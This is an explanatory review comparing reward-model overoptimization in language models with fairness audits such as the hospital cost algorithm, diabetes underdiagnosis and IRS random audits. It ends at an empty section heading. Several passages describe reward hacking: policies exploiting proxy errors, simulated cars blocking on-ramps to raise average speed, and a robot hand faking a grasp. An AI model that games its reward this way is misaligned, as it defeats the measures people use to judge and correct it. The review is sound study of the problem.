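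That conclusion depends on how the error is distributed and whether it is independent of quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. With such errors, a policy can raise its average proxy score as far as one likes by producing a few responses with enormous errors slightly more often. This adds very little KL divergence and leaves true quality unchanged. When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, a weaker KL penalty leads to higher quality. The two reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, though the evidence from random text was ambiguous for one of them. They also thought that real errors were probably not independent of quality.

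An extremal effect occurs when optimization moves into a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind is stronger than it was designed to measure. For a reward model, the equivalent is a response unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to be the main cause of β, and so of the decline. If larger proxies generalize better to unfamiliar responses, the effect would also explain why β was smaller for them.

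In a causal effect, someone changes the measure without changing what it is supposed to indicate, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. Similarly, answer length can correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Gao and colleagues expected this effect to look much like the regressional effect in their data, so it would show up in α.

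Adversarial effects involve another agent with its own goals. The usual example is a story about colonial India, where the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Gao and colleagues did not think their policies, which were GPT-3 models, could deliberately manipulate a proxy. They did not assign this effect to either coefficient, and they warned that their formulas might not hold for systems that could manipulate a proxy in this way.

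The assignments are a plausible reading of the curves, but the experiment didn't test them, since it never switched off one effect to see whether β went to zero. The only firm conclusion is that simple noise can't be the whole explanation, because the gold score fell.

The distinction between α and β also leads to a practical prediction. If the decline happens because the policy has moved away from the proxy's training data, developers can collect comparisons of the policy's new responses and retrain the proxy. Suppose they do this k times and each round covers a distance of d/k. Adding up the rounds gives

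R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score but doesn't reduce the losses in α. The formula assumes that both coefficients stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for very large k.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. Overoptimization generally decreased from round to round, and proxies trained on the comparisons from all rounds did best. But for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was safer, because policies that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover.

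### How much improvement can preference data support?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took up the question of data that the 2022 experiment had left without a formula. They write M for the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K for the KL budget, the greatest divergence from the original policy that a developer allows. They found that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

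√min(log M, K)

While K is small, the gain grows with √K, which equals d. This matches the early part of the best-of-n curve. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons contain too little information to justify moving further.

Their proof uses a simplified world in which every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of the responses are relevant to any given prompt. Under these assumptions, no policy can gain more than

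σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K comes from the cost of being selective. A policy that knows nothing about rewards gets the average reward, and to do better it must favor some responses over others, which uses up divergence. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain for any positive number t:

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

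The part of the bound with M comes from counting. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and they provide no information about any others. At best, a policy can find the top response among the about 2pM that are both relevant and in the data. On average, the largest of m draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which gives the rest of the bound. Aouad and colleagues also show how to choose comparisons so that a policy comes within a constant factor of this limit, even if the labels are noisy.

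Because of the logarithm, the gain grows slowly with more data. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises log M only from 6.4 to 12.6. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as much data would increase it by about 40%.

To test the law, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model labeled 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy they tried best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score. They then fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M). For the smallest proxy, R², the share of variation that a curve explains, was:

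| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They don't distinguish √log M from log M for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels log M fitted very slightly better. The evidence for √log M comes from the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, where its advantage was statistically significant. The pattern also held when the researchers reweighted the responses by their proxy scores, which approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

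The test supports the full theory less strongly than those R² values suggest. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so the benefit of more data may come partly from variety. The experiment also never reached the large budgets that the theory allows. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to about 8 nats, so for the largest dataset the data bound would be the tighter one only if p were below about 0.5%. It may well be that low for such varied prompts, but the researchers didn't estimate it. Gold scores were also not bell-shaped for the prompts they examined. The finding that data has steeply diminishing returns looks well supported, but the advice to set K close to log(pM) is hard to apply without knowing p.

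The amount of comparison data also affects how much of the proxy's improvement is real. In best-of-64 experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the average capture index fell from 0.42 with 5,000 comparisons to 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO) or a related method, which trains the policy directly to make the preferred response in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. These methods have no separate proxy for the policy to exploit, so one might hope that they avoid overoptimization.

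In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimization even in methods that don't train a separate reward model. They used three such methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to ones that people had written. As the models moved further from their starting points, this win rate rose and then fell. When the limits on this movement were loose, most runs did best after only a quarter of the training data. The largest model was more resistant to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

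The 2022 reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The experiment therefore supports a curve that rises and then falls, but it doesn't favor either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the preference data, which cover few of the possible responses. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses. Two annotators disagree about which of the first two is better, and nobody has judged the third. DPO's training objective requires only that the first two be equally likely. A policy that gives each a probability of 50% satisfies it, and so does a policy that always gives the third. Training can therefore move probability to responses that no one has compared, without any sign of trouble in the training objective.

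### Finding the place to stop

The peak in the gold score is easy to find on a finished graph, but a developer without gold scores can't find it during training because the proxy score rises both before and after it. The formulas don't help either, since fitting α and β requires gold scores.

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, the proxy was a score based on written grading criteria. In a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising and reached 72%. By step 600, the policy was worse than it had been at step 240.

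Other signals from training are not much better. Rafailov and colleagues found no strong relationship between a model's performance and either its training loss or how accurately it ranked the preference pairs. *EvalStop* (2026) compares automatic rules for ending a run. A rule that ended runs when the training loss leveled off caught only 38.3% of overoptimizing runs and also stopped 24.7% of healthy ones. A detector that used an outside evaluation score stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of its alarms were correct.

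Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the best stopping point the hacking threshold and offer an algorithm for finding it under best-of-n. They argue that the gold score has only one turning point, which would make the search simple. But the algorithm requires both the gold and proxy scores for a sample of responses. A developer could pay people to judge a few hundred responses and use the resulting threshold afterward, as long as later prompts resemble those in the sample.

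There is one proposal for doing without the gold score, at least for problems with right and wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose correct answers have a higher average proxy score, but the scores of incorrect answers are more spread out. With few draws, a correct answer usually wins. With many, extreme scores decide the contest, and more of these belong to incorrect answers. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, with averages μ and standard deviations σ, the incorrect answers catch up at roughly

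n = exp[(μ_correct − μ_incorrect)² / 2(σ_incorrect − σ_correct)²]

Yano and colleagues estimate these quantities without knowing which answers are correct. They fit two bell curves to the proxy scores and assume that the curve with the higher average represents the correct answers. Their experimental results on synthetic data and on the scores of real reward models were consistent with the theory.

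The estimate can be very sensitive to the standard deviation of the scores for incorrect answers. If the average scores for correct and incorrect answers are 1 point apart and the standard deviation for correct answers is 1, a standard deviation of 1.5 for incorrect answers gives a stopping point of about 7 draws, while 1.25 gives about 3,000. The method also depends on the proxy giving correct answers higher scores on average. If the proxy tends to give wrong answers higher scores on a certain kind of problem, the rule will misclassify them as correct, and the error can't be detected from the proxy scores.

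## Do the two practices measure the same thing?

Fairness audits and overoptimization studies both estimate the average gold value at a given proxy score. With S for the proxy score and G for the gold measure, that is

m(s) = E[G | S = s]

An audit draws this curve separately for each group and compares the curves, without changing the selection rule set by the hospital or employer. An overoptimization study usually has no groups. It selects more and more strongly for high S and records the average G of the results.

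The two are closely connected when selection depends on the score alone, as it does with a threshold or best-of-n. Selection then changes how often each score occurs, but a selected response with a score of 2 is no different from any other with that score. The curve m therefore stays the same, and the average gold score of the selected responses is m averaged over their scores. In principle, someone with an accurate plot of m for a prompt could work out the best-of-n results without running the experiment, but best-of-10,000 depends on m at scores that ordinary samples almost never reach.

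Reinforcement learning doesn't have this property, because it can find new kinds of response with the same proxy score but a different gold score. This may be part of why Gao and colleagues got somewhat different curves for the two methods when they plotted gold score against proxy score.

A hospital's cut-off is also a form of optimization. A patient in the top 3% of scores is about 33 times as likely to be picked in a random draw from that group as in a random draw from everyone. The KL divergence from the full population is therefore log(1/0.03), or about 3.5 nats, roughly the same as for best-of-90 sampling. Referring everyone above the 55th percentile to a doctor gives only 0.8 nats. So the care-management algorithm was already under moderate optimization when Obermeyer and colleagues audited it.

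### The chain from construct to behavior

A proxy can go wrong at several points between what people care about and what a system does. In the hospital, the construct was health need, the label was recorded cost, the model's score was predicted cost, and the resulting behavior was a list of patients to enroll. For a language model, the construct is what people want, the label is an annotator's choice, the score comes from the reward model, and the behavior is what the optimized policy writes.

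If we could put the construct C, the label L and the score S on one scale, the total error would split into two parts:

C − S = (C − L) + (L − S)

C − L is labeling error, and L − S is learning error. Optimization changes which cases we average over because it favors high values of S, and so tends to select cases where one or both errors make S too high.

The two calibration tests in the hospital audit separate learning error from labeling error. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs, so the average learning error was about the same in both groups. But they had different amounts of illness, so the labeling error must have differed.

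The 2022 overoptimization experiment removed labeling error by design, because the gold model supplied the labels without noise. When the gold score fell, the cause had to be errors in what the proxy learned from those labels, which optimization had exploited.

Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. When people supply the labels, optimization can also exploit the difference between what annotators choose and what they intend. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. If the gold model had both supplied the labels and judged the robot, the experiment could not have detected that problem, because the gold model would have made the same mistake in both roles.

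### A group error that the average hides

A small example shows how an overoptimization study could miss what an audit is designed to find. Suppose two groups of equal size, W and B, have the same distribution of need G, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy adds random noise with the same spread, and it also underrates everyone in group B by half a point:

Group W: S = G + noise

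Group B: S = G + noise − 0.5

Need and noise vary equally, so on average half of any difference in scores reflects a difference in need. The average need at score s is s/2 in group W. Scores in group B are half a point too low, so the average need there is (s + 0.5)/2. At every score, people in group B therefore have 0.25 more need on average than people in group W.

Now suppose a program admits everyone above a cut-off and gradually becomes more selective.

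| Share of W admitted | Share of B admitted | W admitted for each B | Average need of everyone admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 1.4 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 5.1% | 2.0 | 1.31 |
| 3% | 1.3% | 2.4 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 3.5 | 2.43 |

Researchers studying overoptimization would plot the last column. It never falls, so they would conclude that stronger selection keeps helping. But the two groups have equal needs, so a fair proxy would admit one person from W for each person from B at every cut-off. Instead, the ratio of W to B rises from 1.4 to 3.5.

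Tightening the cut-off increases the harm only in relative terms. Under the looser program, 14 of every 100 people in B lose a place that they would have had in W, and a person in B is 72% as likely to get in as a person in W. At the 3% cut-off, fewer than 2 of every 100 lose a place, but a person in B is only 42% as likely to get in.

This error barely changes the average. If we removed the half-point penalty and kept the number of places at the 3% cut-off the same, the average need of those admitted would rise only from 1.67 to 1.69. A researcher could easily mistake a difference that small for noise.

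A more accurate proxy would widen the disparity between the groups. If the random noise disappeared and the penalty stayed, the correlation between score and need would rise from 0.70 to 0.97, but the gap in need at equal scores would double to 0.5, and the cut-off that admits 3% of W would admit only 0.9% of B. Larger reward models and more data reduce random error, which is why they helped in the overoptimization experiments, but they don't correct a consistent error in the label.

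### An error that ordinary cases hide

Conversely, a proxy may be well calibrated for every group at ordinary scores and fail only at scores that few cases reach.

Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score from the reward model. A random check of 1,000 responses would include no such response about 90% of the time. If a program took the top 3%, about 1 in 300 of those selected would be flawed, which might be tolerable. But best-of-60,000 sampling would return a flawed response more than 99% of the time.

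Kwa and colleagues extended their result on heavy-tailed errors to selection above a threshold, the rule that hospitals use. If the errors are independent of the gold values and have a much heavier tail, the average gold value of those selected eventually falls back to that of the whole population as the threshold rises, so selecting the highest scores does no better than choosing at random. Medical costs could behave this way. Most high bills come from chronic illness, but the very highest might come from car accidents, and admitting only those patients to a program would do little to identify who needs long-term care.

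Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, show how much a gold measure can fall at moderate distances. They used best-of-n to choose answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a general-purpose reward model as the proxy and answer correctness as the gold measure. On school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On harder reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Best-of-512 is only about 5.2 nats from the original policy, not hugely further than the hospital's top 3%.

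They attribute the decline to unusual responses, on which the reward model is unreliable. To find such responses, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When the network predicts badly, the response is probably unusual, so their method subtracts a penalty from the response's score. With this penalty, accuracy on the math problems at n = 512 was 81.1%.

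On the harder problems, choosing responses by the penalized score reached only 11.0%, while ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response reached 22.1%. Learning error may not be the only reason that using the proxy made results worse. A general reward model is supposed to predict what people like rather than what is correct, so labeling error could have contributed too. Unlike the 2022 experiment, this one can't separate the two kinds of error.

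### Rare and common errors

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) presents a toy model with five possible outputs and two proxies, small enough to check by hand.

| Output | Starting probability | Gold score | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
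| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A greatly overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while proxy B greatly overrates the most common output, a. We can calculate the average gold score for best-of-n exactly. If F is the total starting probability of an output and all those with lower proxy scores, then Fⁿ is the chance that none of the n draws scores higher than that output. The probability of returning an output is its Fⁿ minus the Fⁿ of the output ranked just below it by the proxy.

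| Draws | Gold score with proxy A | Gold score with proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.29 | less than 0.001 |
| 4,096 | 0.10 | less than 0.001 |

With proxy A, the gold score rises and then falls, because the first few draws mostly help find output c, and only larger samples are likely to include e. With proxy B, the gold score falls from the start.

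An ordinary calibration check would show that proxy B is miscalibrated, because its average score over the starting distribution is 0.75, while the average gold score is 0.31. Proxy A's average is 0.30, so it looks almost perfect unless someone examines the rare outputs individually.

A weaker optimizer gives some protection against rare errors but not against common ones. Wahi also calculated results for a restricted method, a rough stand-in for rewriting a prompt within a limited budget. At the end of its range, the gold score was still 0.60 with proxy A, but only 0.04 with proxy B. The model doesn't establish which kind of error is more common in real reward models, but it shows that distance from the original policy is a poor guide to harm unless we also know where the errors are.

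Khalaf and colleagues say that under best-of-n and similar methods, the gold curve can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their claim that the curve never turns more than once can't be right in general. Suppose the gold score is 1 for responses between the 90th and 99th percentiles of proxy score and for those in the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average gold score is 0.09 with one draw, 0.73 with 25, 0.31 with 300 and 0.99 with 5,000, so the curve turns twice. It is still reasonable to expect a single peak if the proxy is good up to some score and bad beyond it, but a developer who finds one peak can't be sure that it is the only one.

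### Why a high correlation is not enough

People usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they care about in the cases they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before optimization. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

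The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never reasonable stand-ins. Wahi's proxy B has a correlation of −0.43 with the gold score under the starting distribution, so it is not a proxy by this definition. Proxy A meets the requirement, with a correlation of 0.93, but is still hackable.

The comparison with the base policy also makes the definition of reward hacking stricter than that of overoptimization. With proxy A, overoptimization begins at the ninth draw, when the gold score first drops from its peak, but reward hacking begins only at the 87th, when that score falls below its starting value.

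One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward depends on commute time. When people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter commutes. The cars optimized for speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so this behavior had almost no effect on the original correlation between the proxy and the true reward.

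Laidlaw and colleagues also proved how much a correlation can guarantee. Their result measures distance with the chi-squared divergence (χ²), which grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy favors cases that used to be rare. With both improvements measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

We can apply this to a hospital's cut-off by treating random selection as the base policy. Choosing the top fraction q gives χ² = 1/q − 1. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the correlation has to exceed these values before the formula guarantees that the selected people have more need than average:

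| Share selected | Correlation required |
|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.60 |
| Top 10% | 0.81 |
| Top 3% | 0.92 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.994 |

Even a correlation of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that a program for the top 3% does better than a lottery. These are worst cases, and real proxies often do much better. In the example with groups W and B, the correlation was only 0.70, but stronger selection always raised the average need because the random noise was harmless. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the remaining error is harmless.

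Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy for the worst case. They consider every true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, find the one that is worst for the current policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible against it. Their formula shows that with a correlation of 0.9, the people in the top 3% could be 0.23 standard deviations less needy than average. The worst case has no limit in situations that the base policy never reaches, because the correlation contains no information about them.

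Both papers report improvements in simulated environments. With the best penalty on χ² divergence, the cars in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation achieved a true reward of about −1,150, better than the base policy. But Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the penalty's strength, which a developer without a gold measure could not do. Liu and colleagues avoided this by choosing the value of r that gave the best worst-case result. That value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for simulated insulin treatment. Here r sets how cautious the policy should be, and it may be far from the real correlation.

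A high correlation isn't reassuring in a fairness audit either. In the example with groups W and B, the half-point penalty only lowers the overall correlation between score and need from 0.71 to 0.70. Similarly, in the audit of the hospital algorithm, models trained on different labels made highly correlated predictions but selected very different shares of Black patients.

### Is the hospital algorithm a case of reward hacking?

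Laidlaw and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both cite the hospital audit as a real-world example of reward hacking, but it doesn't seem to fit the definition they use. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own model to predict cost, the 3% of patients with the highest predicted cost had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, or 3.5 times their share. Even with illness as the gold measure, selecting on predicted cost was far better than enrolling patients at random. The harm was in how the program divided its places between Black and White patients with equal needs.

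The answer might change if the base policy were doctors choosing patients without any algorithm. If they would have enrolled sicker patients, using the algorithm could count as reward hacking. The audit has no data on what doctors would have done, so on the current evidence the problem is better described as label choice bias in a score that was useful on average.

The distinction matters because the usual remedies for overoptimization would not have fixed the hospital case. Selecting less strongly would have reduced the relative disadvantage of Black patients, but not the gap in illness at a given score. Replacing the label, meanwhile, does not solve the problem of rare responses that a reward model scores too highly, because the new model will have its own errors that optimization can exploit.

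### Adding groups to reward models

Some researchers have begun to apply group comparisons to reward models. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared the average scores that eight leading reward models gave across eight demographic groups. In every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of groups differed significantly. An average over all users would hide these differences. But a difference in average scores doesn't show that a reward model is biased, since the responses for one group may have been better. The hospital audit avoided this problem by using an independent measure to compare patients who had the same score.

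In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) build group fairness into the training of the reward model. In one version, the average probability that the model gives to the responses people preferred must be the same in every demographic group. They also prove that fairness in the reward model carries over to the policy trained on it.

This brings the two practices closer together, but it assumes the annotators' preferences are correct. If annotators prefer stereotyped answers about one group, a reward model can agree with them equally often for every group and pass the test. The test therefore corresponds to the cost test that the hospital algorithm passed. An equivalent of the illness test would need evidence of response quality that doesn't come from the same annotators. It would also have to be repeated as optimization increased, because a reward model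 that treats groups equally on ordinary responses may not do so on extreme ones.

| | Fairness audit | Overoptimization study |
|---|---|---|
| What is selected | People who already exist, usually by a fixed cut-off | Responses, with best-of-n or training of increasing strength |
| Main source of error | A label that tracks the construct differently in different groups | A learned score that fails on unusual responses |
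| Source of the gold measure | Separate records, such as diagnoses and blood tests | Usually the model that also labeled the proxy's training data |
| Usual remedy | Retrain on a better label | Stop earlier, penalize unusual responses or collect new comparisons |

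## How trustworthy are the gold measures used in fairness audits?

The hospital audit's diagnoses and blood tests came from different records than its costs, but patients had to see a doctor to appear in any of them. If one group is less likely to see a doctor at all, the proxy and the gold measure will share an error that comparing them can't reveal.

A gold measure therefore deserves more trust when it depends less on whatever distorted the proxy. One way to rank such measures is by what has to happen before a person's condition gets recorded. This table lists them from least to most independent.

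| Gold measure | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| Diagnosed illnesses | The patient sees a doctor, who looks for the illness, recognizes it and records it |
| Blood tests in medical records | The patient sees a doctor, who orders the test |
| Blood tests in a health survey | The person agrees to take part, and the survey tests everyone |
| Random tax audits | The tax agency draws the person's return by chance |

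### Counting diagnosed illnesses

If Black patients are less likely to get a diagnosis, the hospital audit understates the bias. At the threshold for automatic enrollment, White patients averaged 3.8 diagnosed conditions and Black patients averaged 4.8. Suppose doctors had diagnosed 90% of the White patients' conditions but only 80% of the Black patients'. The true averages would then be 4.2 and 6.0, a gap of 1.8 conditions instead of 1.0.

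The error could account for the whole gap only if it ran in the opposite direction and was large. Doctors would need to find a share of Black patients' illnesses about 26% higher than the share they find for White patients, for example 95% against 75%. This isn't impossible, since Black patients at the hospital made more emergency visits, and a visit for one problem can uncover another. But the evidence on access to care points toward underdiagnosis of Black patients. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that Black patients see primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related attributes. This difference may be smaller in the audit than in the general population, because the audit compared patients with similar costs, who had probably received similar amounts of care.

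Local differences in how doctors diagnose and record conditions are harder to allow for. Some doctors test more readily than others, and some health systems have a financial reason to record every condition they can. This is less of a problem for the original audit because it took place at one hospital. Optum's replication used national data, so regional differences could have raised or lowered its figure, depending on where Black and White patients lived.

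If underdiagnosis is more common among Black patients, a model that fails the illness test is probably biased, but passing doesn't rule out bias. With the same detection rates of 90% and 80%, two groups with four diagnosed conditions each would really have 4.4 and 5.0. Retraining a model to predict diagnoses removes the error that comes from unequal spending on known illnesses, but patients whose illnesses are undiagnosed still get low scores.

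### Diabetes in a survey that tests everyone

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues could measure underdiagnosis directly because they used a national health survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests. Their sample included about 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70, surveyed between 2011 and 2018. Participants reported whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes, and they were given a blood test whether or not they had a doctor.

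The researchers trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index (BMI), and race or ethnicity. They compared its scores with a broader label that counted anyone with a diagnosis or a positive blood test. The model underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, and the error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Including race didn't prevent this, because the model used it to predict diagnoses more accurately.

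Every diagnosed person counts as diabetic under both labels, so the labels differ only for people whose diabetes doctors had missed, those who tested positive but had never been diagnosed. The comparison supports the view that counting diagnoses makes the hospital's bias look smaller than it is, but it covers only one disease, and all the hospital's patients had insurance.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest unequal access to care as a partial explanation, but how doctors choose whom to test could also matter. Another of their models estimated the risk of diabetes from age and BMI alone. Among people it rated at 1% risk, about 0.5% of White people and 1.6% of Asian people had diabetes. A doctor who decided whom to test by age and weight would similarly underestimate Asian patients' risk, and would miss more cases among them even if everyone visited equally often.

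The biomarkers in the hospital audit fall between diagnoses and survey tests because they don't rely on a doctor's label, but somebody had to order each test. It is less clear than with diagnoses which way this skews the results. If doctors test Black patients only once they have obvious symptoms, the Black patients with results will be sicker than Black patients in general, and the audit will exaggerate the gap. If the sickest Black patients never come in, the audit will understate the gap. Nurses take blood pressure at most visits, so selective testing is less able to explain the difference in blood pressure than the difference in blood sugar.

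### Tax audits chosen by chance

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has a stronger gold measure than hospitals do because it audits a random sample of returns every year, almost line by line, to estimate how honestly people file. Random selection matters because the IRS normally learns what a taxpayer failed to report only by auditing the return, and it chooses most of the returns it audits because it already suspects them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are recorded only for the people somebody selected.

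In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) combined 71,878 of these random audits with records of about 780,000 ordinary ones. They estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the difference was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low- and middle-income workers.

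A difference in audit rates could be justified if one group underreported more tax. To check, Elzayn and colleagues compared claimants who had underreported similar amounts. For a given race and amount of underreporting, the audit rate is

P(audited | race, amount) = P(amount | audited, race) × P(audited | race) / P(amount | race)

Calculating the audit rate for people of a given race who underreported by a given amount requires knowing how common such underreporting is among both audited claimants and all claimants of that race. Ordinary audits can supply the first figure, but only random audits can supply the second. Suppose the IRS audits 2% of a group, and 30% of the people it audits underreported by $2,000 to $3,000. If random audits show that 15% of the whole group did so, the audit rate for people who underreported by that amount is 0.30 × 0.02 / 0.15, or 4%.

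Black claimants tended to underreport larger amounts, but within every decile of underreporting, the IRS still audited them at higher rates than other claimants.

The researchers also used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing returns. Black claimants had lower simulated audit rates than others when the researchers selected the claimants who had underreported the most tax in total, but higher rates when they selected those who had overclaimed the most in refundable credits (which the government pays even to people who owe no tax). The second target is close to the one the IRS describes for its main program for these taxpayers.

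So in the tax case, as in the hospital one, the choice of label accounts for much of the disparity. The claimants who underreported the most were mostly people with business income, who were disproportionately non-Black. Overclaimed credits made up only part of what they owed. Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules on which children a taxpayer can claim. But overclaiming didn't account for the whole difference in audit rates, and Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the IRS's predictive model may have added to it.

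The random audits can't show which target the IRS should use, because the agency could reasonably care about both finding unpaid tax and limiting audit costs. Targeting total underreporting would uncover more unpaid tax, but each audit would cost more because business income is harder to check than a child's eligibility.

Even thorough random audits miss some income, though earlier research found that these errors were concentrated among the richest taxpayers, who don't qualify for the credit. Ordinary audits examine fewer items than random ones, so the two don't measure quite the same thing, but this would distort the comparison only if the difference varied by race.

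Race is the weaker measurement in this study. The IRS doesn't record it, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from names and neighborhood. They calculated the disparity in two ways, then checked the direction of each method's error against about 2.5 million matched voter records from North Carolina, which include self-reported race. One method underestimated the disparity and the other overestimated it, so they report a range. An audit of group differences needs trustworthy data on both group membership and outcomes, and random selection improves only the outcome data.

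Income is a partial exception, because a random audit corrects the reported figure. People who hide income appear poorer than they are, so a comparison based on reported income puts some of them in the wrong group. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), which examined tax audits by income, could regroup nearly all the randomly audited taxpayers by their corrected incomes.

Hospitals could copy the IRS's random audits by giving a full set of tests to a random sample of the people they cover, including those who never make an appointment. This would be expensive, and even the IRS randomly audits only about 15,000 of roughly 150 million returns a year.

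### When two gold measures disagree

Even when everyone is measured, a gold measure isn't trustworthy if it works better for some people than for others. For example, patients and radiologists often disagree about how bad a knee is, and either one's rating could serve as the gold measure.

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a standard scale that researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. If the grade is right, the extra pain must come from something outside the knee, such as stress. If the patients' reports are a better guide, the grade may not reflect some physical damage.

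A study that Obermeyer co-wrote tested these explanations by training a neural network to predict patients' pain from X-rays alone. The reasoning, as summarized in National Academies slides on the study, was that if the image predicts the pain, then the pain is in the knee. The researchers trained the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others. The average difference in pain between Black and other patients was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the difference by 9%, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%.

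The network was not predicting pain only by recognizing a patient's race from the X-ray, because it also predicted pain better than the standard grade did within racial groups. When the researchers removed all the Black patients from the training data, the network explained much less of the racial difference in pain.

The result is good evidence that the radiologists' grade missed something physical, but weaker evidence that patients' reports should be the gold measure in general. The network explained only about 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and more than half of the racial difference remained unexplained. Some of the rest could come from causes outside the knee, or from damage that X-rays don't show.

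Still, an auditor who treated the grade as the truth because a specialist had assigned it would have concluded that Black patients' extra pain had little to do with their knees. This could affect treatment, since patients with worse grades are more likely to get surgery. In a simulation, replacing the grade with the network's prediction raised the share of Black patients' knees that would qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. The study couldn't determine whether those patients would do well after surgery.

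### Arrest and offending

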